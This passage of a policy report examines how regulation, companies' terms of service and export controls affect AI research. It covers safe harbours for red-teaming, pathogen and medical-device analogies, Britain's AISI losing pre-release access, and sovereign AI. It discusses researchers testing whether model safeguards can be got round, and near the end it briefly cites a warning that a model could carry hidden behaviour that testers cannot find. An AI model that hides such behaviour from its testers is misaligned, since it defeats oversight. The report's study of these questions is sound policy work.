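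The bill's supporters said that open models help with certain kinds of research, and accepted that the bill might make developers "think more carefully about releasing models", which they thought would be good when the risks were unreasonable. So the two sides largely agreed about the direction of the effect, but disagreed about its size and about whether researchers would lose models they ought to have.

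They also disagreed about research into safety itself. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, expected "reasonable care" to keep safety practice from changing, because a company that did exactly what its competitors did would be hardest to sue. The supporters expected it to make companies adopt new methods. Both could happen, since a developer might copy a better test that a court would expect it to use, but avoid inventing one that no court had seen. A published standard that listed acceptable tests and allowed any other test at least as good would give developers more freedom to experiment.

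Neither letter includes data. Signatures are a poor substitute, since both campaigns collected them through web forms and at least four names appear twice on the opponents' list. The closest evidence of an actual effect is a comment from Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of Nous Research, that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. That would have moved research to another state without necessarily reducing it. The governor then vetoed the bill, so the predictions couldn't be checked. SB 53, which replaced it, is a weak test of them because it doesn't make developers pay for catastrophes the way SB 1047 would have.

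Researchers would have kept the open models they had already downloaded. Research would have suffered gradually, as the open models that people could still use fell further behind the frontier.

### When a company's own terms deter research

Companies as well as governments can deter researchers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' terms of service were discouraging independent tests of released models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the paper's 23 authors, had argued against licensing the year before.

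AI companies' terms of service typically forbid users to get round a model's safeguards or make it produce hateful or dangerous material. Researchers have to try to do these things to test the safeguards. The company can then take legal action or close the researcher's account, often without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Since researchers use the same accounts for their other work, a single test can endanger several projects.

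Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and the company repeatedly suspended his account. Replacing accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

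Researchers adapted in ways that made their work less useful. Some delayed tests until they had seen what happened to others, or chose milder attacks over those that might reveal the most. Some told only close contacts what they had found. Much of the testing used Meta's Llama 2, because researchers could download it and experiment without an account that a company could close. This gives some support to Gonzalez's point about open models, at least for research on safeguards.

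These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They acknowledged that the sample was skewed towards people who had gone ahead with safety research and left out anyone whom the terms had stopped altogether, so the problem could be worse than they describe. But they had no count of abandoned projects, and they were campaigning for a change that would help them.

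"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compares seven developers' policies and proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue a researcher who acted in good faith and followed set rules, such as protecting users' privacy and keeping a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise would cover claims under American laws against computer hacking and bypassing copyright protection. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also promise not to shut the researcher's account, or at least to hear an appeal and restore it.

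A company would need some way to tell researchers from criminals posing as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities, government bodies or non-profit groups could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. They also opposed letting the company alone judge good faith, which Meta and Anthropic then did for the security research they protected. That seems right, since a company has a reason to doubt the good faith of a researcher whose findings embarrass it.

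OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, although its limits remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, still concluded that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that helps organisations work with outside security testers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the safe harbour covers people who study safety and other unexpected behaviour as well as conventional security flaws. It is voluntary, so it helps only with companies that adopt it, and those probably already treated researchers best.

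Here a government could increase research by requiring each developer to report whether it protects outside testers and how many accounts it suspended during their research. A safety institute could vet the testers. Approval before release would help much less, since the terms of service would still apply to an approved model.

### American controls on dangerous pathogens

Biologists have worked under much stricter rules. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to several Americans, and five people died. Congress responded with laws in 2001 and 2002 that tightened control of "select agents", which are dangerous microbes and toxins such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. Laboratories had to register and accept inspections, and staff had to pass a government security check before handling them.

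*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) counts papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, along with their authors, institutions and American funding. For comparison, it uses *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and was not on the list. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) gives the number of papers per $1 million of funding, and the last column is calculated from its figures.

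| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella*, not on the list | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Research on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the laws can't have caused the whole increase. If costs would have risen by the same proportion in all three fields without the laws, then the laws made anthrax research about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola research about 1.5 times as expensive.

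Even these adjusted figures may exaggerate the effect of the rules. Funding for research against bioterrorism grew sharply after 2001. If a government doubles its spending on a disease and puts all the new money into secure buildings and animal trials, papers per dollar will halve without any new regulation. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) notes that the researchers could not match funding to particular papers. Morse adds that they did not account for the kind of research the money paid for, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. These criticisms are fair, although Morse had some reason to defend the original scheme because he had helped design it and worked for the agency that ran the controls.

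The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose after 2002, and new scientists entered the field at a higher rate even after Dias and colleagues allowed for the extra funding. Many of the newcomers soon left, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Work spread to more institutions, although critics had expected a few approved laboratories to dominate. International collaboration grew for Ebola but fell for some research on anthrax. In interviews, scientists said the rules made collaboration slower and more tedious, and nearly all complained about the paperwork.

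Morse cites surveys with similar results. In 2004 and 2005, more than 20 per cent of the scientists who worked with these agents said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security. Yet in a later survey, 93.4 per cent agreed that the government should regulate the agents. Many also worried that an accidental breach could damage their careers, and a clear general standard can reduce that kind of uncertainty.

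So the controls probably made research more expensive, but the government was paying for much more of it at the same time. This is somewhat reassuring for supporters of AI oversight if they also support more public spending on research. The total number of papers is therefore a poor measure of deterrence, since generous funding can hide a large rise in costs.

The comparison with AI has an important limit. The anthrax rules fell directly on researchers, who must possess live anthrax to study it, whereas the reporting laws for frontier models apply to developers, and an academic can use the model without registering anywhere. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a law requiring permission to download an open-weight model. The security checks also barred some foreigners from handling the agents, namely people in the United States illegally and most nationals of countries that the State Department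 had named as sponsors of terrorism. Commerce's letter about Fable, by contrast, covered every foreign person.

At first the full rules applied to every agent on the list, and critics complained that this held back work on the less dangerous ones. In 2010 an executive order told officials to identify the most dangerous agents and tailor the security rules to them, and a federal panel chose 13. Legislators who start with a broad definition of the AI they regulate may also have to go back and single out the most dangerous systems.

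### First-of-kind medical devices

Medical devices offer better evidence about approval before sale. Before a company can sell a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) compared the first device of each kind with those that followed and found that the first spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer in the approval process.

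An earlier version, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), describes the data, which cover 847 devices in 249 categories whose makers applied between 1977 and 2007. Drugs followed the opposite pattern from devices. Among 693 new drugs, the earlier a company entered a market, the faster it tended to get approval. The FDA had well-established rules for testing drugs, but devices varied so much that it often had no set way to judge a new kind of device.

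Stern put the cost of the delay at more than 7 per cent of the total cost of bringing a device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* gives the figures as $6.7 million on top of an average of $94 million. Small companies seem to have responded by letting others go first. In heart devices, the share of financially constrained companies was 25 to 52 per cent lower among pioneers than among those that followed.

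Stern found little sign that unfamiliar technology caused the delay. The FDA sometimes put a device into a new category because its design had changed, even though the agency already understood the technology. It did this in 1997 with implantable defibrillators, which correct a dangerous heart rhythm, over a decade after approving the first one. The first device in a new category still took longer to approve. Once Stern accounted for the new category, whether the technology was new did not help explain the delay.

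Published rules seem to have sped up approvals considerably. Stern looked at nine kinds of device for which the FDA issued formal guidance after it had approved several products. Approval times for later applicants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months. One of the nine was the drug-coated stent, which holds open a blocked artery. The FDA received the first application in 2002 but didn't publish its criteria until 2008, by which time it had approved four. Its staff had also gained experience with stents by then, which may explain some of the improvement.

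This evidence supports Ball's complaint about the American government's actions in June 2026, when nobody outside the administration knew what would satisfy it. It also suggests that an authority should publish its criteria, even incomplete ones, before it starts holding models back. A general standard is an alternative to gatekeeping, but it could therefore also make gatekeeping less of a deterrent to research.

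The figures themselves do not transfer to AI. The devices Stern studied waited about 18 months on average, while the American AI Security Act would allow 60 days at most. If the first model of a new kind took 34 per cent longer than a routine 30-day review, that would add only about ten days. A device maker can survive a delay of 7.2 months, but the same delay would outlast the few months in which a frontier model earns most of its money. The FDA could write guidance for stents because later stents resembled earlier ones, whereas guidance for a frontier model might be out of date by the time the next one arrived.

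Stern could observe only devices that reached the market, not those that companies abandoned or never started, so the delay she measured may not reflect the most serious kind of deterrence.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) came closer to measuring deterrence by comparing innovation in types of device for which the FDA had loosened its rules with innovation in types for which it had not. The number and quality of new technologies rose in the types with looser rules, most strongly among small and inexperienced firms. This is good evidence that approval costs can suppress innovation. However, the FDA presumably chose devices that it thought it could safely regulate less, so the result is much stronger evidence about over-regulating ordinary products than about removing checks on the most dangerous ones.

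Europeans also disagree about whether stricter medical device rules are driving companies away. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review article, says that until recently the evidence that they are came largely from companies' own reports.

 

A patent's term starts when the inventor files it, so each extra month of review leaves one less month of protected sales. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which giving makers of the riskiest devices up to three more years of protection raises development effort for the European market by about 13 per cent. That figure depends on the model's assumptions. AI developers also rely less on patents than on staying ahead of their competitors, and a longer patent would not restore a lost lead.

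### What institutes give researchers

An institute can also make research easier. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, its evaluation software, as open source. A university group that uses it doesn't have to build its own system for giving a model tasks and scoring the answers. That month the British government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks. In July 2025 AISI and partners at home and abroad launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control.

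These sums can pay for many experiments on existing models, but together they would not cover one training run at the American threshold. Grant-holders therefore still depend on developers for the models they study, and a grant doesn't stop a developer from suspending their accounts.

Published methods can save researchers from repeating mistakes. After the first joint test, researchers testing a model's mathematical ability could learn that limiting the length of its answers might change its score by several points. AISI's report on its July accident gave other laboratories a reason to check their own internet access before they had a similar accident. An institute that only approved releases could also publish such lessons, but it would have fewer chances to learn them if developers did all the testing.

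Grants and software are what an institute puts into research, and they are easier to count than the research that results. Some grant-holders would have written the same papers with other funding. A fair test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one over several years. To test Inspect's effect, a researcher could compare how quickly groups produced new evaluations before and after adopting it, with groups that used other software as a control.

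## Whether a country needs its own frontier AI: a comparison of countries

Britain pays for AISI's tests, software and research grants, although no British-owned company trains models at the frontier. Some politicians and researchers think most other countries should also use, test and regulate frontier models without building their own. Critics fear that these countries will depend on foreign companies and governments that may refuse to supply them. "Sovereign AI" means AI capacity that a country controls itself, from data centres to models, and the two sides disagree about how much of it a country needs.

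### The argument and its opponents

*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, argues that "not every country needs to build frontier models". It reasons that few states can afford the computing power, that a country benefits mostly by using AI widely, and that it can keep enough control by choosing its suppliers carefully and employing people who can evaluate what it buys. In the foreword, Blair called the instinct to build everything at home understandable but wrong. The United States Studies Centre's *Why Australia shouldn't pursue sovereign AI* argues against a national foundation model for Australia. The British government has taken a similar position. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, technology secretary Liz Kendall is quoted as saying that sovereignty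 was "not about isolationism".

Others think this leaves countries too exposed. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from Oxford, says that states without frontier models must choose between "dependency" and "weakness". If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can take their data, restrict the service or withhold the best abilities. If they limit their use of those systems, they fall behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns of permanent dependence on the United States and China, and calls for a joint effort by middle powers, countries with some wealth or influence that trail those two.

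In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, advised middle powers to import frontier AI and called the wish to build it themselves their core mistake. In June, just after American export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable, Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, worked out what it would take for them to build frontier AI. He still preferred deals for access, but thought they would fail if the best models became decisive for wealth and defence while the American government remained unpredictable.

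People who say that a country needs its own frontier AI may mean that its businesses need good AI, that nobody should be able to cut off its access to AI, or that it should have a say in how companies control dangerous models. A domestic frontier model would help much more with some of these aims than with others.

### What a frontier developer costs

An article published by the OECD compares training a model to writing a book, and running the model to printing copies. A book costs the same to write however many people read it, but each country needs enough printing capacity for its own readers. According to the article, training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and may cost several billion within a few years.

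A developer also has to pay for staff, experiments and data centres. Leicht estimated that a group of countries starting now would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres that draw 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to limit opposition at home, such as subsidies for electricity bills | $80 billion |
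| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up when they leave American companies | $65 billion |
| Buying teams and technology from existing companies | $25 billion |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI agents to help write code in the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht admits that his figures for chips and data centres could be off by a lot, though he thinks they are the right order of magnitude. Even half that total would be far more than governments now spend. Britain has set aside £1.6 billion (about $2.2 billion) for sovereign AI, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of this, £500 million is for British AI companies and £1.1 billion is for hardware. Leicht reports that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25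 billion a month to rent one cluster of chips, so the entire British allocation would cover less than eight weeks of that rent.

Private money doesn't close the gap either. In June the British government celebrated pledges of £6 billion ($8.1 billion) for AI infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI* (2026) compares this with the $700 billion that four American companies will probably invest in 2026, about 86 times as much. Song and colleagues estimate that America has around 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent.

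Testing frontier models is much cheaper than developing them. AISI costs £66 million (about $90 million) a year, while Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, roughly 1,400 times as much. Many countries could therefore afford a serious testing institute, though hardly any could fund a frontier developer.

### Using AI that others built

A country's businesses need access to good AI, but who trained it makes little difference to most of them. A German hospital that uses an American model to summarise patients' notes would get the same help from an equally good German model, as long as it can keep buying access and protect the notes.

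It is harder to say whether a country needs the very best model. Wired-GOV's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that models near the frontier are good enough for the vast majority of uses, including manufacturing, health care and shipping. Leicht disagrees because he expects AI to make tiny advantages matter in more industries, as they already do in high-frequency trading, where companies spend heavily to act microseconds before their rivals.

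Each is probably right about different markets. Suppose firms are equally large, and a frontier model raises a firm's productivity by 12 per cent while the previous generation raises it by 10 per cent. Average productivity rises by 6 per cent in a country where 60 per cent of firms use the older model, but by only 3.6 per cent in a country where 30 per cent use the frontier model. Wide adoption matters more here than a slightly better model. But where the best product takes most of the sales, as in some kinds of software, a firm using the frontier model might drive one using the older model out of business.

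Neither case requires a country to own the model. Ownership would bring in sales revenue, but only if customers preferred the model to the leading ones. Leicht points out that even xAI now rents computing power to a competitor, which suggests that being close behind the leaders is a poor business. A government that wanted growth would usually do better to spend the money helping firms use AI.

### When a supplier raises prices or cuts access

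Dependence is more worrying when the supplier can change the terms. Leicht distinguishes several dangers, which call for different precautions.

| What a supplier might do | What a country can do in advance |
|---|---|
| Raise prices, or sell it a weaker version | Build software that can switch between several companies' models |
| Ration the service when computing power is short | Use suppliers in several countries, and own some data centres |
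| Cut off access altogether | Run its most sensitive systems on secure domestic computers, and keep a less capable model in reserve |

He notes that a country can stockpile oil before a shortage but can't stockpile AI, because a model that runs on American servers stops working as soon as somebody there switches it off. The June suspension showed that an ally could lose access overnight over a dispute in Washington that had nothing to do with it.

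A domestic frontier model would give a country some protection, but the country would still depend on foreign chips. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and American companies design most of them. Chatham House concludes that even the United States and China can't be fully self-sufficient in AI. In a sudden dispute, depending on foreign chips is less dangerous than depending on a foreign model, because installed chips keep working after an export ban. Domestic data centres would therefore provide some security even if they ran a foreign model.

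Britain is paying for a modest version of this. Cosine, a London company, plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign on a public British supercomputer and have it ready by the end of 2026. Customers such as banks and defence companies could run it entirely on their own computers. According to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026), Cosine describes it as a frontier model, but the model was still at the design stage when the company said so. It could be useful to a bank that cannot send customers' data abroad, even if it doesn't match the best American models.

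A domestic supply also needs affordable power. In April OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data-centre project in Britain, partly because industrial electricity there cost four times as much as in Texas.

### Britain's dispute over access

The third need is a say in how companies and governments control dangerous models. Until September 2026, Britain seemed to have that say without a British-owned frontier developer. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American parent company controls its models. AISI had nevertheless tested Mythos and Fable before their release, as a minister told the House of Lords in June.

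On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model, The Indian Express reports. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this restriction. Nobody had confirmed it, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a Financial Times article.

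On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was "our policy with every new frontier model", according to ITPro. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. Either American officials had already finished testing Astra by then, or the policy was newer than the official implied.

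On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, the AI minister, then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name them all, so it is unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1. He was confident about future access, but said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

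The dispute shows that a foreign government can interrupt AISI's work with a request, even when the developer and the institute have an agreement. It is much weaker evidence that Britain needs a frontier model. If Britain had built one, AISI could have tested that model, but it would still have had no right to test Mythos 5.1. AISI needs to test foreign models because criminals and hostile states will use whichever model suits them. A British frontier developer might have given ministers something to bargain with, such as American access to British models, but that would be a very expensive way to gain leverage.

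The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the lack of statutory powers to obtain models among ten gaps in British safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk to accept.

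Such a law would have most force over companies that want to sell in Britain, since few would give up the British market to avoid a test. It would be less useful before a model went on sale, and might not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to anyone in Britain. A British order could also require a company to hand over a model that American export controls forbade it to share.

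The European Union relies on its market in the same way. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) urged the United States to use the institutes' network partly to influence the EU's rules for frontier developers, because almost all of those developers were American. The EU had no leading frontier company, but the American think tank still considered its rules important enough for the United States to try to influence.

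Britain is also trying to lead through its expertise. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's help to other countries and said that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting. This gives Britain influence over the agenda, but the countries where most frontier developers are based would have to agree. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

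### Six countries on other paths

Several governments support their own models, though most of these programmes are far too small to reach the frontier. All six countries below can use the public versions of American models. But in April, AISI was the only institute outside the United States that could test Mythos Preview.

| Country | What it builds | What it tests | Other access in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
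| Switzerland | Apertus, an open model from public universities | It was not a founding member of the institutes' network | Can inspect every part of its own model |
| South Korea | Models from competing Korean teams | Took part in the network's joint tests | Domestic models as an alternative |
| Canada | Public supercomputers and a fund to help firms use them | Took part in joint tests and published advice on reporting results | Models from Cohere, a Canadian company |
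| India | A model from the start-up Sarvam, with state support | Its institute concentrates on standards, local risks and Indian data | Domestic models for Indian languages |
| Japan | A national programme backed by SoftBank, Sony and Honda | Helped lead joint tests across languages | Mythos for selected banks, reportedly |
| Singapore | SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages | Led joint tests of agents on fraud and data leaks | Works with American and Chinese suppliers |

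Apertus gives an idea of what a small country can do. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and they trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a sixteenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The final run would cost about $9 million at the price assumed earlier for rented chips, $14 million for 10²⁵ operations. The team published the model's weights, training data and methods, so researchers can study how it learned what it knows, which commercial developers rarely allow. Taylor and Tan want countries to expand public access to Apertus, but they accept in *Public AI is the new multilateralism* that such models have to close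 a capability gap with the frontier. Apertus is therefore good for research and public services, but it cannot replace access to a model like Mythos.

South Korea has been more ambitious. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to compete to build models that reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of leading foreign models. But a model that reaches that percentage on a benchmark could still lack an important capability. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out within months of each other, but only Astra could solve AISI's hardest cyber range. If Korea's main concern is cyber defence, it should compare its models on particular tasks as well as on average scores.

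Canada emphasizes computing power more than a national model. Chatham House says its strategy responds directly to high costs and limited domestic capacity. The Canadian developer Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha this year, so companies outside the United States and China have begun to pool their staff and technology.

Japan shows how access to frontier AI can become a diplomatic favour. According to a report cited in *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Mythos. The banks could use it to find flaws in their own systems, but a country that receives access as a favour may lose it in a later quarrel.

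Singapore has adapted both American and Chinese open models, including Alibaba's Qwen, instead of training everything from scratch. This is cheap and suits local languages, but the next version of Singapore's models depends on companies continuing to release their weights.

These countries have their own models, but their governments did not get into the April tests, while Britain got in without a model of its own. AISI's skill and Britain's long security relationship with the United States probably both helped, but a comparison of so few countries can't show which mattered more.

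### Institutes that specialise and share

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* suggests that a middle power could specialise, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several places. Specialisation and sharing also make sense for safety institutes, most of which are much smaller than AISI.

CSIS argued in 2024 that institutes could save staff and money by dividing up the work. Suppose ten institutes each want results in five areas, and testing a model in one area costs $1 million. If every institute tests all five areas, they spend $50 million in total. If two institutes test each area and share the results, the total is $10 million. The second test in each area is worth the extra money, because the network's joint exercises found that competent testers can get different scores from the same model.

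Institutes can divide some of the work according to their strengths. An institute in Kenya or Singapore can judge answers in local languages better than one in London. Only a few institutes have the staff and security clearances to test whether models could help someone develop weapons. Most of the network's ten members have no frontier developer, but they can still help write the network's guidance.

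Sharing has limits, though. A developer may let one institute test an unreleased model only if it keeps the details secret, and a warning without details is hard to act on. Specialisation also spreads the effects of a dispute to more countries. If nine countries had relied on AISI for cyber tests, the White House's request in September would have left all of them without early results. They would need another institute with its own access, or at least an agreement that developers must not withdraw access without notice.

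### Building a frontier model together

Countries that want a frontier model could share the cost. Leicht thinks the likeliest partners are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea have useful skills, but they depend on American security guarantees, so he doubts they would reliably join. He compares the ownership to that of Airbus, with governments taking the early risk and owning the resulting company.

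The project would have to buy American chips to compete with American companies. Leicht's plan is to threaten to withhold things the Americans need, such as the European machines that print the finest circuits on chips. *Against Comparative Advantage* doubts that middle powers can use such leverage, because they would have to withstand American retaliation in trade or defence. Dependence on American chips is a serious weakness because the countries would need the project most when relations with Washington were bad, which is also when Washington would be most likely to block the chips.

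Leicht himself thinks the project probably won't happen. He told Reed (2026) that probably no treasury would now agree to pay its share, and that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost. He estimates that even with the money, the project would need about two years to deploy a frontier model.

Joint development would let the member governments see up close how one frontier developer works, which would help with oversight. But it would also make them owners of the company they had to regulate. A finance minister who had put $50 billion into the project would not want a safety institute to delay the first product. The project would need independent testers at least as much as a private developer does.

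A cheaper plan is to stay a few months behind the leaders. *Against Comparative Advantage* proposes national laboratories that would build a fallback and share work with one another, while importing frontier models would remain the priority. It notes that the World Bank said in 1969 that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, but by 1981 was calling the country's new steelmaker the most efficient in the world. The example is a good reason not to dismiss a country's prospects too early, but it is one success among many industrial projects, and steelmaking advanced more slowly than AI does.

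In *The Moonshot*, Leicht rejects this as a half measure. He argues that if America withholds its best models and they prove decisive, a weaker model won't help, and if America doesn't withhold them, importing is cheaper. His argument doesn't account for short interruptions like the one in June. A hospital that lost its usual model for 18 days would be better off with one from the previous year than with none. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommended keeping a weaker developer, such as France's Mistral, as a joint fallback for European allies, which is a more persuasive position.

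### Open-weight models as a fallback

A country may not have to pay for that fallback, because it can download an open-weight model. In July 2026 AISI estimated that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If a supplier cut off a country that had a suitable open model and enough chips to run it, users would lose a few months of progress instead of all their AI. The lag could still matter a lot for defence. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, a model 4 to 7 months behind could complete tasks about a third to half as long as those the best models could.

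The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and the gap may be larger or smaller on other tasks. It could also grow. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed and Meta did the same with Muse Spark, partly because the model triggered Meta's own safety thresholds. The essay also warns that a Chinese model might contain hidden behaviour that testers can't reliably find, which rules it out for many military uses. A country could reduce that risk by using open models from several places, though it would then have to test them all.

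Any institute can test an open-weight model without permission, but criminals can download it too. The lag between closed and open models is therefore also the time defenders have to prepare. If a closed model becomes able to break into hospital networks in January, an open model may be able to do the same between May and August. An institute that tests the closed model in January can give hospitals four to seven months' warning, which they would lose if it waited for the open version.
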